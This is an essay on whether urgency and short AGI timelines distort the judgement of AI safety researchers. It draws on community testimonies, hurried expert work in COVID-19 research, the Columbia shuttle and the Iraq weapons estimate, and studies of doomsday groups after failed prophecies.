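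Another commenter objected that universities have bad pay and scarce jobs, while AI safety is well funded, so if people in AI safety are just as unhappy, the subject itself may be to blame. The first commenter replied that many people in AI safety do face those pressures. By one estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while training programmes' organisers expected to offer 2,000–2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships last only a few months, after which the fellow has to apply for something else. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had also done another. Fellows whose funding is about to end face a deadline unrelated to AGI, and a survey that asks only about stress won't show whether that deadline or AGI is the cause.

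Larger surveys of effective altruists give a milder picture, though few respondents would have been working on AI full time. *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, which describes an early survey of 303 people, warns that its estimates are noisy and asks for the movement's annual survey to repeat the work. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most people asked in the 2022 annual survey said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health, but notes that people who had left after bad experiences were probably under-represented. *Knowing too much alone*, an essay about AI-related anxiety, reports no known study specifically of people in AI safety and governance, and acknowledges that its reasoning is "mostly by analogy rather than by data".

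### Taking AI seriously for the first time

In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (Salamon, 2020), Anna Salamon said that over twelve years she had talked with "small hundreds of people" who were first coming to believe that AI may transform or destroy the world. She thought the experience was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

Salamon compared the two experiences because in each, a person who gives up one belief may also drop others that don't depend on it. Someone who stops believing that God explains the fossils may conclude that her friends' lives no longer matter, without noticing that this doesn't follow. In the discussion under the essay, Salamon listed similar confusions about AI. People wondered whether they were still allowed to spend money on themselves, or whether ordinary moral rules held when so much was at stake. Someone might go to the beach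 with friends because it was on her to-do list as a way to prevent burnout, then find she couldn't take an interest in anything they said.

One item on the list concerns reasoning directly. Salamon wrote that to take AI risk seriously, people have to accept arguments that aren't formal mathematics, approved by universities, or based on much feedback from events. Some then wonder whether they should take all sorts of other unproven ideas seriously too. If this is common, the harm to judgement would show up in beliefs about diet or spirituality as much as in AI timelines. It would come from a change in what people count as a good argument, so it could affect even someone whose median AI timeline is 2060.

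Salamon's title refers to a way people can learn to see less. A child whittling a stick gets better at predicting wood, and so learns about the world. A tutor may unintentionally learn how to get students to signal that they have understood, which hides his failures from him. People can do the same to themselves, individually or as a group. A research team in a hurry might learn which questions make meetings run long and stop asking them, and everyone would experience this as becoming more efficient. Salamon later said she wasn't very satisfied with the distinction between learning that reveals and learning that hides, though it had been more useful than what she had before.

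She saw these people because many came to the Center for Applied Rationality or moved in the circles around it, so she can't say what happens to those who absorb the same ideas and carry on as normal. She also said that no single confusion on her list affects most people who encounter the subject, and that people often have these confusions at first and then get over them.

People who replied to her essay offered competing explanations. Zvi Mowshowitz thought people were behaving more like converts than like people who had lost a faith, because they had found something enormously important that they might be able to influence, and everything else seemed worth sacrificing for it. Kaj Sotala, who had experienced most of the disruptions, attributed them to feelings of guilt and worthlessness that he had before he thought about AI. He had reacted the same way when a depressed friend clung to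 him for help, asking himself what right he had to rest. He suspected that people with such feelings are also more likely to seek out a community that promises correct answers and a way to redeem themselves. If so, some of the distress among people in AI safety began before they joined.

Another commenter noticed that the confusions seemed rarer among people who worked full time on existential risk than among others who took it seriously. Perhaps the full-time staff had already recovered, perhaps fragile people didn't get hired, or perhaps it helps to have colleagues who share one's worries. Under any of these explanations, employees in a survey would look healthier than the wider group of people who hold the same beliefs.

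A commenter, rosehadshar, decided to take work more seriously, knowing that this was risky and expecting that knowledge to be enough protection. It "totally wasn't", and rosehadshar became stressed and exhausted, then for a while treated the job as an ordinary nine-to-five. Telling researchers about the dangers of urgency may therefore do little to protect them.

The most detailed report of narrowed thinking came from Ben Pace, who later reviewed Salamon's emergency post. At university he avoided people who didn't care about existential risk, because they seemed unimportant. For about six months he began meetings with friends by listing 10 to 15 possible topics and ranking them by usefulness, which put many of the friends off. On his 20th birthday he gave ten of them a half-hour presentation on his life plan. A week later he realised that he had explained how to judge a plan but not how to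 come up with one. He also saw that he had just adopted an option other people talked about, publishing machine learning papers, which was a terrible choice for him.

That resembles the early closure that Kruglanski and Freund produced in the laboratory. But when Salamon asked what had caused his difficulties, Pace named a fear about grades as one of the main causes. He believed his career depended on doing well at university, and he said this led to motivated reasoning and tunnel vision. He became more willing to explore once he saw that he could get work through people who trusted him. He didn't mention a date for AGI in his answer. He also called the difficulties "transitional problems" and said that the ideas had greatly improved his competence and his life overall, which an interview at age 20 would have missed.

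### Taylor's account of MIRI in 2017

Jessica Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2015 to 2017, before she wrote *The AI Timelines Scam*. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalled being told at a conference in early 2017 that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away, and the leaders of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) also came to expect it sooner. One person noticed that his estimate only ever got shorter and decided to shorten it all the way at once.

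His decision was sound if the drift came from evidence he had been too slow to accept, but if it came from a series of persuasive colleagues, he was extrapolating their influence on him. The forecast was for 5 to 15 years from 2017, so it remains open until 2032.

MIRI then became very secretive. Taylor said its researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, and had to go through an executive who could connect people with similar projects. People discouraged her from publishing a post on when AI would arrive, arguing that discussing it openly could bring AI sooner. She thought AGI was probably further off, and someone in the community told her she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject that way of arguing.

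In October 2017, Taylor had a psychotic break. She wrote that it involved psychedelic drugs, which she had used while trying to fix several deep mental problems at once, and that she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Months of severe depression followed. During the illness she believed that she had destroyed parts of the world. She asked whether this was surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that a blog post might destroy parts of the world. She had also come to feel that solving the alignment problem was uniquely her job.

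Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who said his profession biased him, replied that Taylor had left out important context. He blamed drugs and a circle of people, hostile to MIRI, who taught that ordinary society was corrupt. He later amended his comment to say that the man he had held mainly responsible disagreed with him, and that the two were still trying to establish what had happened. Taylor objected that Alexander was crediting one man's conversation with an extraordinary power over other people's minds. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she noted that her post had fallen from above 200 points before his comment to 61, while the comment had risen to 382. The votes show whom readers believed, but most of those readers had not witnessed the events themselves.

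Nobody can settle the cause from this one case, because Taylor's timeline disagreements, her sense of responsibility, the secrecy, her friends, the drugs and the loss of sleep all overlapped. Time pressure, a common explanation, seems to have been absent, since she said she had no trouble with an overfull calendar and that MIRI imposed relatively little time pressure.

Her illness is therefore poor evidence about urgency and judgement, but the rules she described are more useful. They applied to everyone, and former colleagues can confirm or deny them. If researchers can't ask what a colleague is working on, they can't point out her mistakes, however calm they all are. If doubting a short timeline counts as arrogance, people will voice fewer doubts. In her account, belief in short timelines made it harder for the group to correct itself, even if no individual member was frightened. MIRI's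 leaders may have thought this harm was worth accepting to avoid helping someone build AGI, and she gave no example of a research error that the secrecy let through.

Taylor was responding to Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research, another ambitious group in the San Francisco Bay Area, and argued that the two places had much in common. Someone who had worked at MIRI over almost exactly the same period saw a large difference between them but agreed that it was a good time to re-examine how safe such organisations were. Another commenter said that people at Leverage had worked 75 hours a week and so had less time to work out that the place was bad for them. This applies Salamon's argument about slack to the decision to quit, but it is a guess about other people's reasoning, without evidence that those who worked fewer hours left sooner.

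### Fear that travels through a network

In a 2025 forum argument about what METR's measurements of task length imply, a commenter suggested that fear was spreading through the AI safety community. The commenter described the community as an information network in which some clusters hold very similar beliefs, and timelines are one of the things that divide them. In this account, people's emotions shape how they interpret evidence, and it is hard to stay calm if you think AGI may come in two years and will probably kill you. The evidence about AI progress is so hard to read that many people rely on the general mood, and because that mood is anxious, fear in the network "amplifies itself".

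The commenter supported this only with personal experience of how hard it is to discuss timelines with people who have short ones. They did not measure anyone's fear, map who talks to whom or compare the group with a less connected one. The post's writer, who was sceptical of short timelines, agreed with the comment and regretted having been so combative. So at least some of the strong feelings in that conversation were a sceptic's, and sceptics also talk mostly to one another.

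Some independent evidence suggests that people in the field misjudge their colleagues' mood. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports an earlier finding that alignment researchers didn't generally expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues considered promising.

Misjudging colleagues' timelines in this way could shorten everyone's own timelines even if nobody were afraid. If every member of a group had a median forecast for AGI of 2035 but believed the others' was 2029, and each moved a third of the way towards the others' supposed view, they would all end up at 2033. They would have changed their forecasts without learning anything about AI, by deferring to an opinion that nobody held. An anonymous poll would quickly correct this. If fear is what shortens timelines,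 publishing the poll should help less, because people would still be afraid after learning that their colleagues expect AGI later than they had thought.

### People who say it steadied them

Some people close to AI don't dread AGI. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Qureshi (2026) interviewed Sun, a writer who has spent time among AI developers. She recalled someone at a conference workshop who worried less about what would happen to people after AGI than that the "monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. She didn't think this was the majority view. But someone who holds it could expect AGI very soon and feel nothing that a survey of anxiety would detect, yet have at least as strong a motive to misread the evidence as an anxious person.

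Others are worried but hedge. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *AI Timelines and Human Psychology*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse said she found the arguments for short timelines, which she took to mean two to five years, somewhat more convincing than those for long ones. She called the trend in AI's abilities concerning. But she pointed out that benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to check, complained about people who extend the trend to every kind of work, and described herself as "very, very, very uncertain" about whether AI would rapidly accelerate its own development.

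One LessWrong writer described moving from despair to a frantic need to act, then to disappointment that other people were already trying most of the same ideas, and finally to steady work that might be marginally useful. The writer recommended alternating between looking for the most useful project and working on it long enough to make progress, and resting at the first suspicion of burnout. The writer had once believed in saving hard and postponing pleasures, but now urged readers to take trips, sing karaoke and spend money on things that would improve their lives. This account is some evidence that a person can accept very short timelines and still keep searching for better options, which Salamon feared people in an emergency would stop doing.

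A reader who replied had also had their worldview overturned by AI, and now felt able to "actually achieve things". This reader had become calmer by learning to be at ease with the possibility of disaster while staying motivated to prevent it, rather than by accepting a date, and worried that the post treated doom as almost certain. The two writers recommend much the same way of life but hold different beliefs, so the belief may not be what steadied either of them. Both had also recovered well enough to give advice.

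The LessWrong writer's timeline shows why the wording of survey questions matters. The writer expected radical change within one to four years, but explained in a footnote that this was roughly a 50% interval and that the change could take about ten years longer. The writer added that "emotionally", one to four years "feels most correct". A respondent asked only for a date might give either the one they would bet on or the one that feels true. Researchers could ask for both, then check which better predicts how much respondents save, which projects they drop and how long they spend checking their work.

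## Expert work done under deadlines in other fields

Experts in medicine, spaceflight and intelligence have done important work in a hurry, and outsiders have later examined it for mistakes. These reviews offer evidence about whether conclusions suffer, which researchers' accounts of their own feelings can't provide. The cases are more realistic than laboratory experiments on students, but nobody assigned the deadlines at random, and each case has possible explanations other than haste.

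### Medical research in the first months of COVID-19

For *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021) collected 686 clinical studies of COVID-19 published by 14 May 2020. They matched 539 of these with studies of the same type from the same journals a year earlier. Journals took a median of 13 days to accept the COVID-19 papers, compared with 110 days for the earlier ones.

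Jung and colleagues used standard checklists to score the papers on criteria such as whether the patients were representative and whether the researchers measured outcomes reliably. A case series describes patients without a comparison group, a cohort study follows groups of people over time, and a case–control study compares people who have a condition with people who don't.

| Type of study | Maximum score | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
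|---|---|---|---|
| Case series | 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort | 8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control | 8 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

The same pattern appeared in studies of diagnostic tests, where 23% of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, compared with 45% of the earlier ones.

Some of the gap was unavoidable because the disease was new, and nobody could have followed a COVID-19 patient for a year by May 2020. One item on the checklists is whether researchers followed patients for long enough. Among case series, 57% of the COVID-19 papers met this standard, compared with 97% of the earlier papers. This item accounts for about two-fifths of the difference in average scores for case series and about three-tenths of the difference for cohort studies.

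But the COVID-19 papers also did worse on the other items for these two types of study. Excluding case series, 4 of 262 COVID-19 studies had calculated in advance how many patients they needed, compared with 30 of 262 earlier studies. Such a calculation takes little time, but more of the COVID-19 studies used existing records, and researchers using those often can't choose how many patients they have.

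COVID-19 case series and cohort studies that journals accepted in under 13 days scored lower on quality checklists than those that took longer. Acceptance time measures how fast the journals worked, and the researchers may have worked at a different speed. Hurried reviewers may have missed faults, or editors may have knowingly accepted weaker papers because doctors needed information. Knowingly accepting weaker papers needn't be bad judgement, since a description of twenty patients is worth more when nobody knows the disease than after thousands of cases. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and Jung and colleagues acknowledged that a low score doesn't mean a paper's conclusions were wrong.

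A later study, *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (2023), criticised this comparison for not adjusting for other differences between the two sets of papers. It found that clinical trials may have been designed no worse than usual during the pandemic, and by some measures better. Both results could be right, because only 6 of Jung's 686 papers were randomised trials, and quality may have fallen mainly in quick observational studies.

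*Following the science?* (2021) compared 54 COVID-19 papers with papers on other subjects published in the same four leading medical journals in the same months. A third of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, compared with 73% of the others, and the gap was about as large after adjusting for journal, study design and several other factors. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* also found that COVID-19 papers were of lower quality than other papers from the same period in highly ranked journals.

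Even so, many of the papers on other subjects had probably taken years, while no COVID-19 study could have taken more than about five months. These comparisons therefore reflect the effect of having less time, and can't show whether alarm made researchers use that time badly.

Urgency may also have affected which questions researchers chose. By the end of June 2020, the American trials registry listed 230 COVID-19 trials involving the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. Jung and colleagues blamed much of this effort on one poorly designed, quickly published study. Later evidence showed no benefit from the drug. A few good trials could have settled whether the drug worked and left the other researchers free to test something else.

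### How one trial was both fast and sound

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, began in March 2020. In June it reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among about 2,100 patients randomly assigned to the drug, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of about 4,300 who received usual care. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths.

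A small trial might have finished sooner, but it would probably have missed the benefit of dexamethasone. Many early drug trials for COVID-19 planned to recruit only about 100 patients. If the true death rates were the ones the RECOVERY trial found, a trial with 50 patients in each group would have had about a 5% chance of detecting the difference.

The RECOVERY trial saved time mainly by reducing waiting. Regulators approved its plan in a fraction of the usual time, and the organisers released their main findings before journals had finished reviewing them. The organisers kept random assignment and a large number of patients, which made the results trustworthy.

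They also spread the work over many hospitals that all followed a single plan. A hospital that admits ten suitable patients a week would need more than twelve years to recruit 6,400, but a hundred such hospitals would need less than seven weeks. This works only for tasks that people can divide. A hundred AI safety researchers can run an experiment on a hundred models, but they can't solve one conceptual problem a hundred times as fast.

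RECOVERY and the weak papers came out of the same pandemic, so the emergency alone can't explain why some of the work was bad. Experience may be part of the explanation, because RECOVERY's organisers had run large trials before. An inexperienced team that copied RECOVERY's pace might not have known which steps it could safely shorten.

### A launch date that stayed fixed

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that pressure to meet a launch date had contributed to how NASA handled the danger from foam.

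NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA feared losing political support for extending it if this launch was late. The date was realistic when planners settled on it in 2001, but by late summer 2002, delays meant that NASA would have to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it.

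NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the Node 2 launch date. Employees found it funny because they didn't think they could make the date, but it also reminded them of what headquarters cared about. In monthly briefings for the head of NASA, more than half the slides typically dealt with how many spare days remained before the launch. Managers recovered days by reducing some tests, running more tasks in parallel and planning work over the holidays.

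By December 2002 the schedule had no spare time left. The managers estimated that Node 2 would probably launch one or two months late, but the official target stayed the same. They were therefore accepting extra risk for a date they no longer expected to meet.

NASA planned to modify Columbia for space station flights as soon as it returned from its last flight, which wasn't going to the station. Three months before that flight, another shuttle had lost foam from the same part of the tank as Columbia later did. NASA had classified every earlier loss it had noticed from that part as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that somebody had to fix the problem or show that it was safe before the next launch. This time, managers chose a weaker category and asked for a report on the cause, due after the next launch. They then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight as well.

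NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam wouldn't come off that area on the next flight. The Board found that foam had come off on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures to tell, or about 10%. Those seven include Columbia's last flight and two flights where nobody noticed the foam loss at the time.

While Columbia was in orbit, NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of the damaged wing, but managers declined to get them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked mostly how the foam strike might affect the next launch. She had attended the meeting that accepted the argument for flying after an earlier foam loss, and she called that argument "lousy" in an email during Columbia's flight.

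### Was the schedule to blame for Columbia?

The main rival explanation is that NASA had slowly got used to foam coming off the tank. Engineers designed the shuttle on the assumption that the tank would shed no debris, but on the first flight in 1981 debris damaged so many heat-resistant tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. Each safe landing afterwards made foam seem less dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept events that violate their own rules.

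This process began long before anyone chose the Node 2 date. In 1992, for example, NASA dealt with a foam loss by declaring the damage an "accepted flight risk" two days before the next launch. If the October 2002 loss had received the usual classification, managers might still have found a similar reason to fly.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because schedules can cause people to relax their standards. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that when engineers can't meet strict safety criteria in time for a launch, people subtly change the criteria, often using arguments that seem logical. Earlier schedules may therefore have helped make foam loss acceptable, even if the Node 2 date did not.

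The Board concluded only that the importance of keeping to the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including those about the October foam loss. The change of classification fits this, but it happened only once. Managers had another reason to launch soon, since the next flight had to collect a space station crew approaching their 180-day limit in orbit.

*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the Board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. The Board thought the evidence supported the workers. It also heard that staff received praise for each spare day they found and that nobody wanted to be the one to say they couldn't make the date. Managers who reward good news in this way may not notice the pressure they create, so asking them may not reveal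 it.

### The estimate on Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons. These estimates are the most authoritative joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies. They usually take several months, but the agencies wrote this one in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpile of biological weapons, no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons and no evidence that the nuclear programme had restarted after 1991.

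*The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* (2004), by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, considers whether haste weakened the estimate. Many analysts told the committee that it had. One from the Department of Energy said that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". A State Department analyst disagreed with a claim about drones and said the speed of the process was why he hadn't joined the Air Force's written dissent.

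The rush also made the estimate sound more certain than it should have. The summary stated that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons, though analysts would have preferred to write "we assess that" it does. The estimate also included an unqualified claim that Iraq was vigorously pursuing uranium from Africa. These slips mattered because, as one analyst pointed out, many people read only the summary.

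Most of the analysts thought they would have reached the same main conclusions with more time. The committee agreed that more time might have corrected some minor inaccuracies, but didn't blame the deadline for the fundamental flaws. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar conclusion in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005). The commission also noted that the time pressure might have been avoidable, because the CIA hadn't told the officials who write such estimates about an earlier Senate request in July.

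The commission put more blame on what the analysts already believed. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had gone on deceiving inspectors, so it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq was still hiding weapons. But according to the commission, this suspicion hardened into a presumption over the years, and analysts began to require proof that Iraq didn't have such weapons.

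The CIA thought Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, although they had the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. If Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, the statement should not have changed anyone's estimate of what the tubes were for. Instead, the analysts treated evidence against their theory as further support for it.

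The analysts also built judgements on earlier ones without accounting for the uncertainty in the earlier ones. Suppose an analyst makes three judgements, each with an 80% chance of being right if the one before it is right. The chance that all three are right is only about 51%. An analyst who remembers only the 80% for the last judgement will be much too confident. The same can happen to an AI forecaster who extrapolates a benchmark, infers a research speed-up from it, and then infers a date for AGI from the speed-up.

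The three-week deadline in 2002 also can't explain why the errors continued long after it had passed. Most of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball. By January 2004, travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq at a time when he claimed to have been at a weapons facility there. The CIA didn't withdraw his reports until May 2004, and by March 2005 its weapons analysis centre still hadn't published a reassessment of Iraq's biological programme. Two analysts who had pressed for reassessments said they had been told to leave the centre.

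Even so, the inquiries may have underestimated the harm from haste. The analysts could only guess what they would have written with more time. Software professionals were similarly sure that a client's figure hadn't affected them, although the experiment showed that it had. But haste would have been a convenient excuse, and most of the analysts didn't use it.

A short deadline and a strong assumption might also do more damage together than separately. In laboratory studies, people in a hurry hold more firmly to their first judgement. A committee of nuclear experts tried several times to meet about the aluminium tubes, but had not managed to by the time the agencies agreed the estimate. The commission left open whether a meeting would have changed the judgement. The dissents some agencies published were closer to the truth than the majority's view, so a longer debate could have given the dissenters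 a better chance of persuading others.

### The approaching war

The analysts described a second kind of urgency, which the inquiries' conclusions about the deadline don't cover. They knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, and this led them towards worst-case analysis. Readers of the estimate weren't told this.

Worst-case analysis makes sense when deciding whether to give soldiers protective suits, but politicians deciding whether to go to war need to know how likely it is that the weapons exist. The analysts seem to have let the consequences of missing a real danger affect their estimate of how likely it was. In planning for early AGI too, high stakes can justify preparing for the possibility but not assigning it a higher probability.

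This is better evidence that felt urgency affects judgement than anything in the COVID-19 comparisons, because the analysts themselves identified the approaching war as an influence. It's still uncertain how much their judgements would have changed without the approaching war, because they already suspected Iraq and the attacks of September 2001 had made everyone more worried about missing a threat.

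Political pressure is another possible explanation. The commission found no evidence that it had changed any of the analysts' judgements, though it thought some analysts had sensed that views outside the consensus would be unwelcome. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, takes the charge of political influence more seriously. He points to a July 2002 draft of the CIA's public paper on Iraqi weapons, written two months before Congress insisted on the estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. If officials had already chosen their message by then, giving the analysts six months might have made the estimate more careful without changing how anyone used it.

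### Time pressure and creative work

Intelligence analysts and shuttle managers mostly had to judge evidence, but AI safety researchers also need new ideas. In a study published in 2002, the psychologist Teresa Amabile and her colleagues asked 177 people on project teams at seven American companies to keep daily diaries. People generally did less creative thinking on days when they felt under great time pressure.

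People who felt they were "on a mission" were an exception. They understood why the work was urgent and could work on one task uninterrupted for much of the day. On more typical high-pressure days, people moved between meetings and unrelated demands, and felt busy but made little progress. Interruptions may therefore explain some of the damage that people attribute to deadlines.

The diaries can't establish this, because the researchers observed people's working days but didn't control them. A project that is going badly can both create time pressure and leave people without ideas. Having a good idea may also make someone feel that she is on a mission. A company could test the explanation by randomly choosing teams to work without meetings for the last two weeks before a deadline, then asking outsiders who don't know which teams were chosen to judge the results.

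The exception also covers days or weeks of intense work, so we can't infer from it whether anyone can keep that up for years. And it concerns how people work on a task they have already chosen, so a team that feels it is on a mission may still produce many clever ideas for a project it should have abandoned.

### Looking for haste in AI developers' incident reports

AI developers have published their own reports on incidents involving their systems in 2026, but searching these for mentions of haste is an unreliable way to tell whether there was any. After the Columbia shuttle accident, a report based only on interviews with NASA's managers would have found no schedule pressure, while one based only on interviews with its workers would have found a great deal. If an AI company's report doesn't mention haste, there may have been none, or the company may have asked only the people who set the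 schedule.

A company might also have reasons to favour one explanation. Admitting that it rushed could expose it to lawsuits or regulation. But blaming haste might be more comfortable than admitting that its staff didn't understand the system, since it can promise to slow down.

Dated records would be better evidence than either kind of statement. Investigators could check when a company planned to release a model, which tests it shortened or postponed, and whether anyone moved the deadline for a safety review to after the decision the review was meant to inform. They could also interview staff anonymously.

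To judge whether running late contributes to incidents, investigators would need the same records for projects that went well. Suppose 60% of the projects that led to incidents were behind schedule. If 60% of the projects without incidents were also behind schedule, the comparison gives no evidence that lateness contributed. If only 20% of them were, the odds of an incident were six times as high for late projects. Official inquiries rarely make this comparison because governments don't usually set up commissions to study hurried work that succeeded.

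### When fast work holds up

RECOVERY suggests that people can work quickly without much loss of quality if they cut waiting time and keep the steps that would reveal a mistake. An AI researcher could get faster access to computing power or publish before peer review, while keeping her control group. Dropping the control group would also save time, but she might not find out if her result was wrong.

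A rushed team needs a check that it can't weaken. NASA had a good rule that foam loss should delay the next launch until someone had dealt with it. But the people responsible for the schedule could exempt the foam loss from the rule by putting it in a different category. An AI company's safety tests would have the same weakness if the managers of a late product could decide which tests were mandatory.

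An outside critic can help a team notice assumptions that all its members share. The Silberman–Robb commission recommended groups of analysts who are "licensed to be troublesome" and whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. It warned that these groups must not simply argue for a more alarming version of the same view, as a group had done in the 1970s. It also saw them as only part of the solution, because analysts need to consider other explanations for each piece of evidence from the start, instead of waiting for someone to attack the finished report.

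Early conclusions do less harm when people return to them. Jung and colleagues advised doctors to revisit the first COVID-19 studies as stronger evidence appeared. Lifland and colleagues attached a warning to their hurried November update. Such a warning is useful if the forecasters then look for errors and publish corrections before people use the forecast to make decisions they can't reverse. NASA also planned to return to the foam problem, but its report was not due until after Columbia's flight.

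The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted that deadlines are an important management tool, but recommended that NASA regularly review whether the extra risk of meeting them was still acceptable. A research group that plans around AGI arriving in 2028 could likewise list the checks it is skipping because of that date. Whenever its forecast changes, it could use the list to decide which checks it now has time to restore.

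## Groups that expected a catastrophe by a known date

NASA's managers were working towards a launch date that their own organisation had chosen, whereas members of doomsday movements have prepared for a date on which they expected the world to end. Once that date passes, outsiders can see whether the members drop the belief, adjust it or hold it more firmly. Critics sometimes compare people with short AI timelines to these movements, but the best-known study of how believers react to a failed prediction is unreliable.

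### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. She thought aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter saw a chance to test their theory that people who are deeply invested in a belief, and have fellow believers around them, will keep it after events disprove it and will try harder to convert others. They and several paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe.

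In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that this happened. Several times, the saucers did not arrive when expected. Early on 21 December, Martin announced a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned away most reporters now contacted the press themselves. The book helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable having a belief and evidence against it in mind together, and look for ways to relieve the discomfort.

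In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed notes from the study to argue that the book's main claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group was recruiting before the predicted date. Martin's chief followers, the physician Charles Laughead and his wife Lillian, had publicised the prophecy, and a magazine had printed two of Charles's letters about it. Martin said her job until the cataclysm was to gather new followers. In early December, she spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The book presents this as an exception, but treats a similar talk with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as evidence of a recruiting drive.

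The researchers also influenced what they were observing. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to come, he pressed members to admit the failure and mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation. Outside, he told Charles Laughead that his own faith was weak and asked for help. Laughead, who had just lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings, replied that he had "cut every bridge" and couldn't afford to doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message saying the flood had been called off.

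The group soon broke up. One of the paid observers saw no recruiting on Christmas Day. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically. Her later followers filled 24 books with her teachings but didn't defend the prophecy, or the message that explained its failure, in any of them.

### What is left of the claim

Kelly makes a strong case about recruiting but a weaker one about whether members kept believing. By his own account, they did so for some days, and he found no record that either of the Laugheads ever recanted. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens. According to the 1956 book, the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955 because a different psychic had predicted it. They still trusted this kind of prophecy after giving up the first one.

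Kelly counts Martin's remark to the magazine as recanting, but it can also be read as a way to avoid admitting she was wrong. Charles Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Both reinterpreted the prediction after it failed, which is close to what Festinger's theory predicts.

Later studies generally didn't find the rise in recruiting that the psychologists had predicted. Hardyck and Braden studied Pentecostals who kept their belief after their apocalypse didn't come but didn't try harder to convert others. A Baha'i group shrank and lost enthusiasm after its date passed, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates harmed recruiting. Two influential reviews nevertheless concluded that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to study, and that several groups the reviews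 counted as survivors had collapsed.

A group can also look more convinced after a failed prediction if its doubters leave, even if no one becomes more convinced. Of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived, the psychologists counted eight as heavily committed, seven as somewhat doubtful and 18 as hardly members. If everyone but the eight had left, the committed share would have risen from 24% to 100%. The same thing could happen in AI safety. A 2030 survey of people who still expect AGI within two years would miss everyone who had changed their mind. Researchers would instead have to follow the people who held that view in 2026, including those who left the field.

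### Five dollars now or five hundred later

Members of a doomsday group may claim to be more certain than they are. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, taught that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to five months of horror before the world was destroyed. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars spreading the message. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested whether his followers really believed the prediction by offering them money that would be worthless if he was right.

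Researchers approached people leaving Camping's Bible study on the two Sundays up to and including 15 May, and analysed the choices of 23 Family Radio members. Each could have $5 straight away or a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted date. Participants marked every later amount, up to $500, that they would prefer to $5 now. A coin toss then decided whether the choice would count, and a random draw set the later amount, so nobody could gain by misstating their preferences. For comparison, 29 Seventh-day Adventists were offered the same choice. They also expect Christ to return soon, but their church doesn't set a date.

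The median Adventist was willing to wait for $7. All but one of the Family Radio members refused to wait even for $500, and the remaining member required $200.

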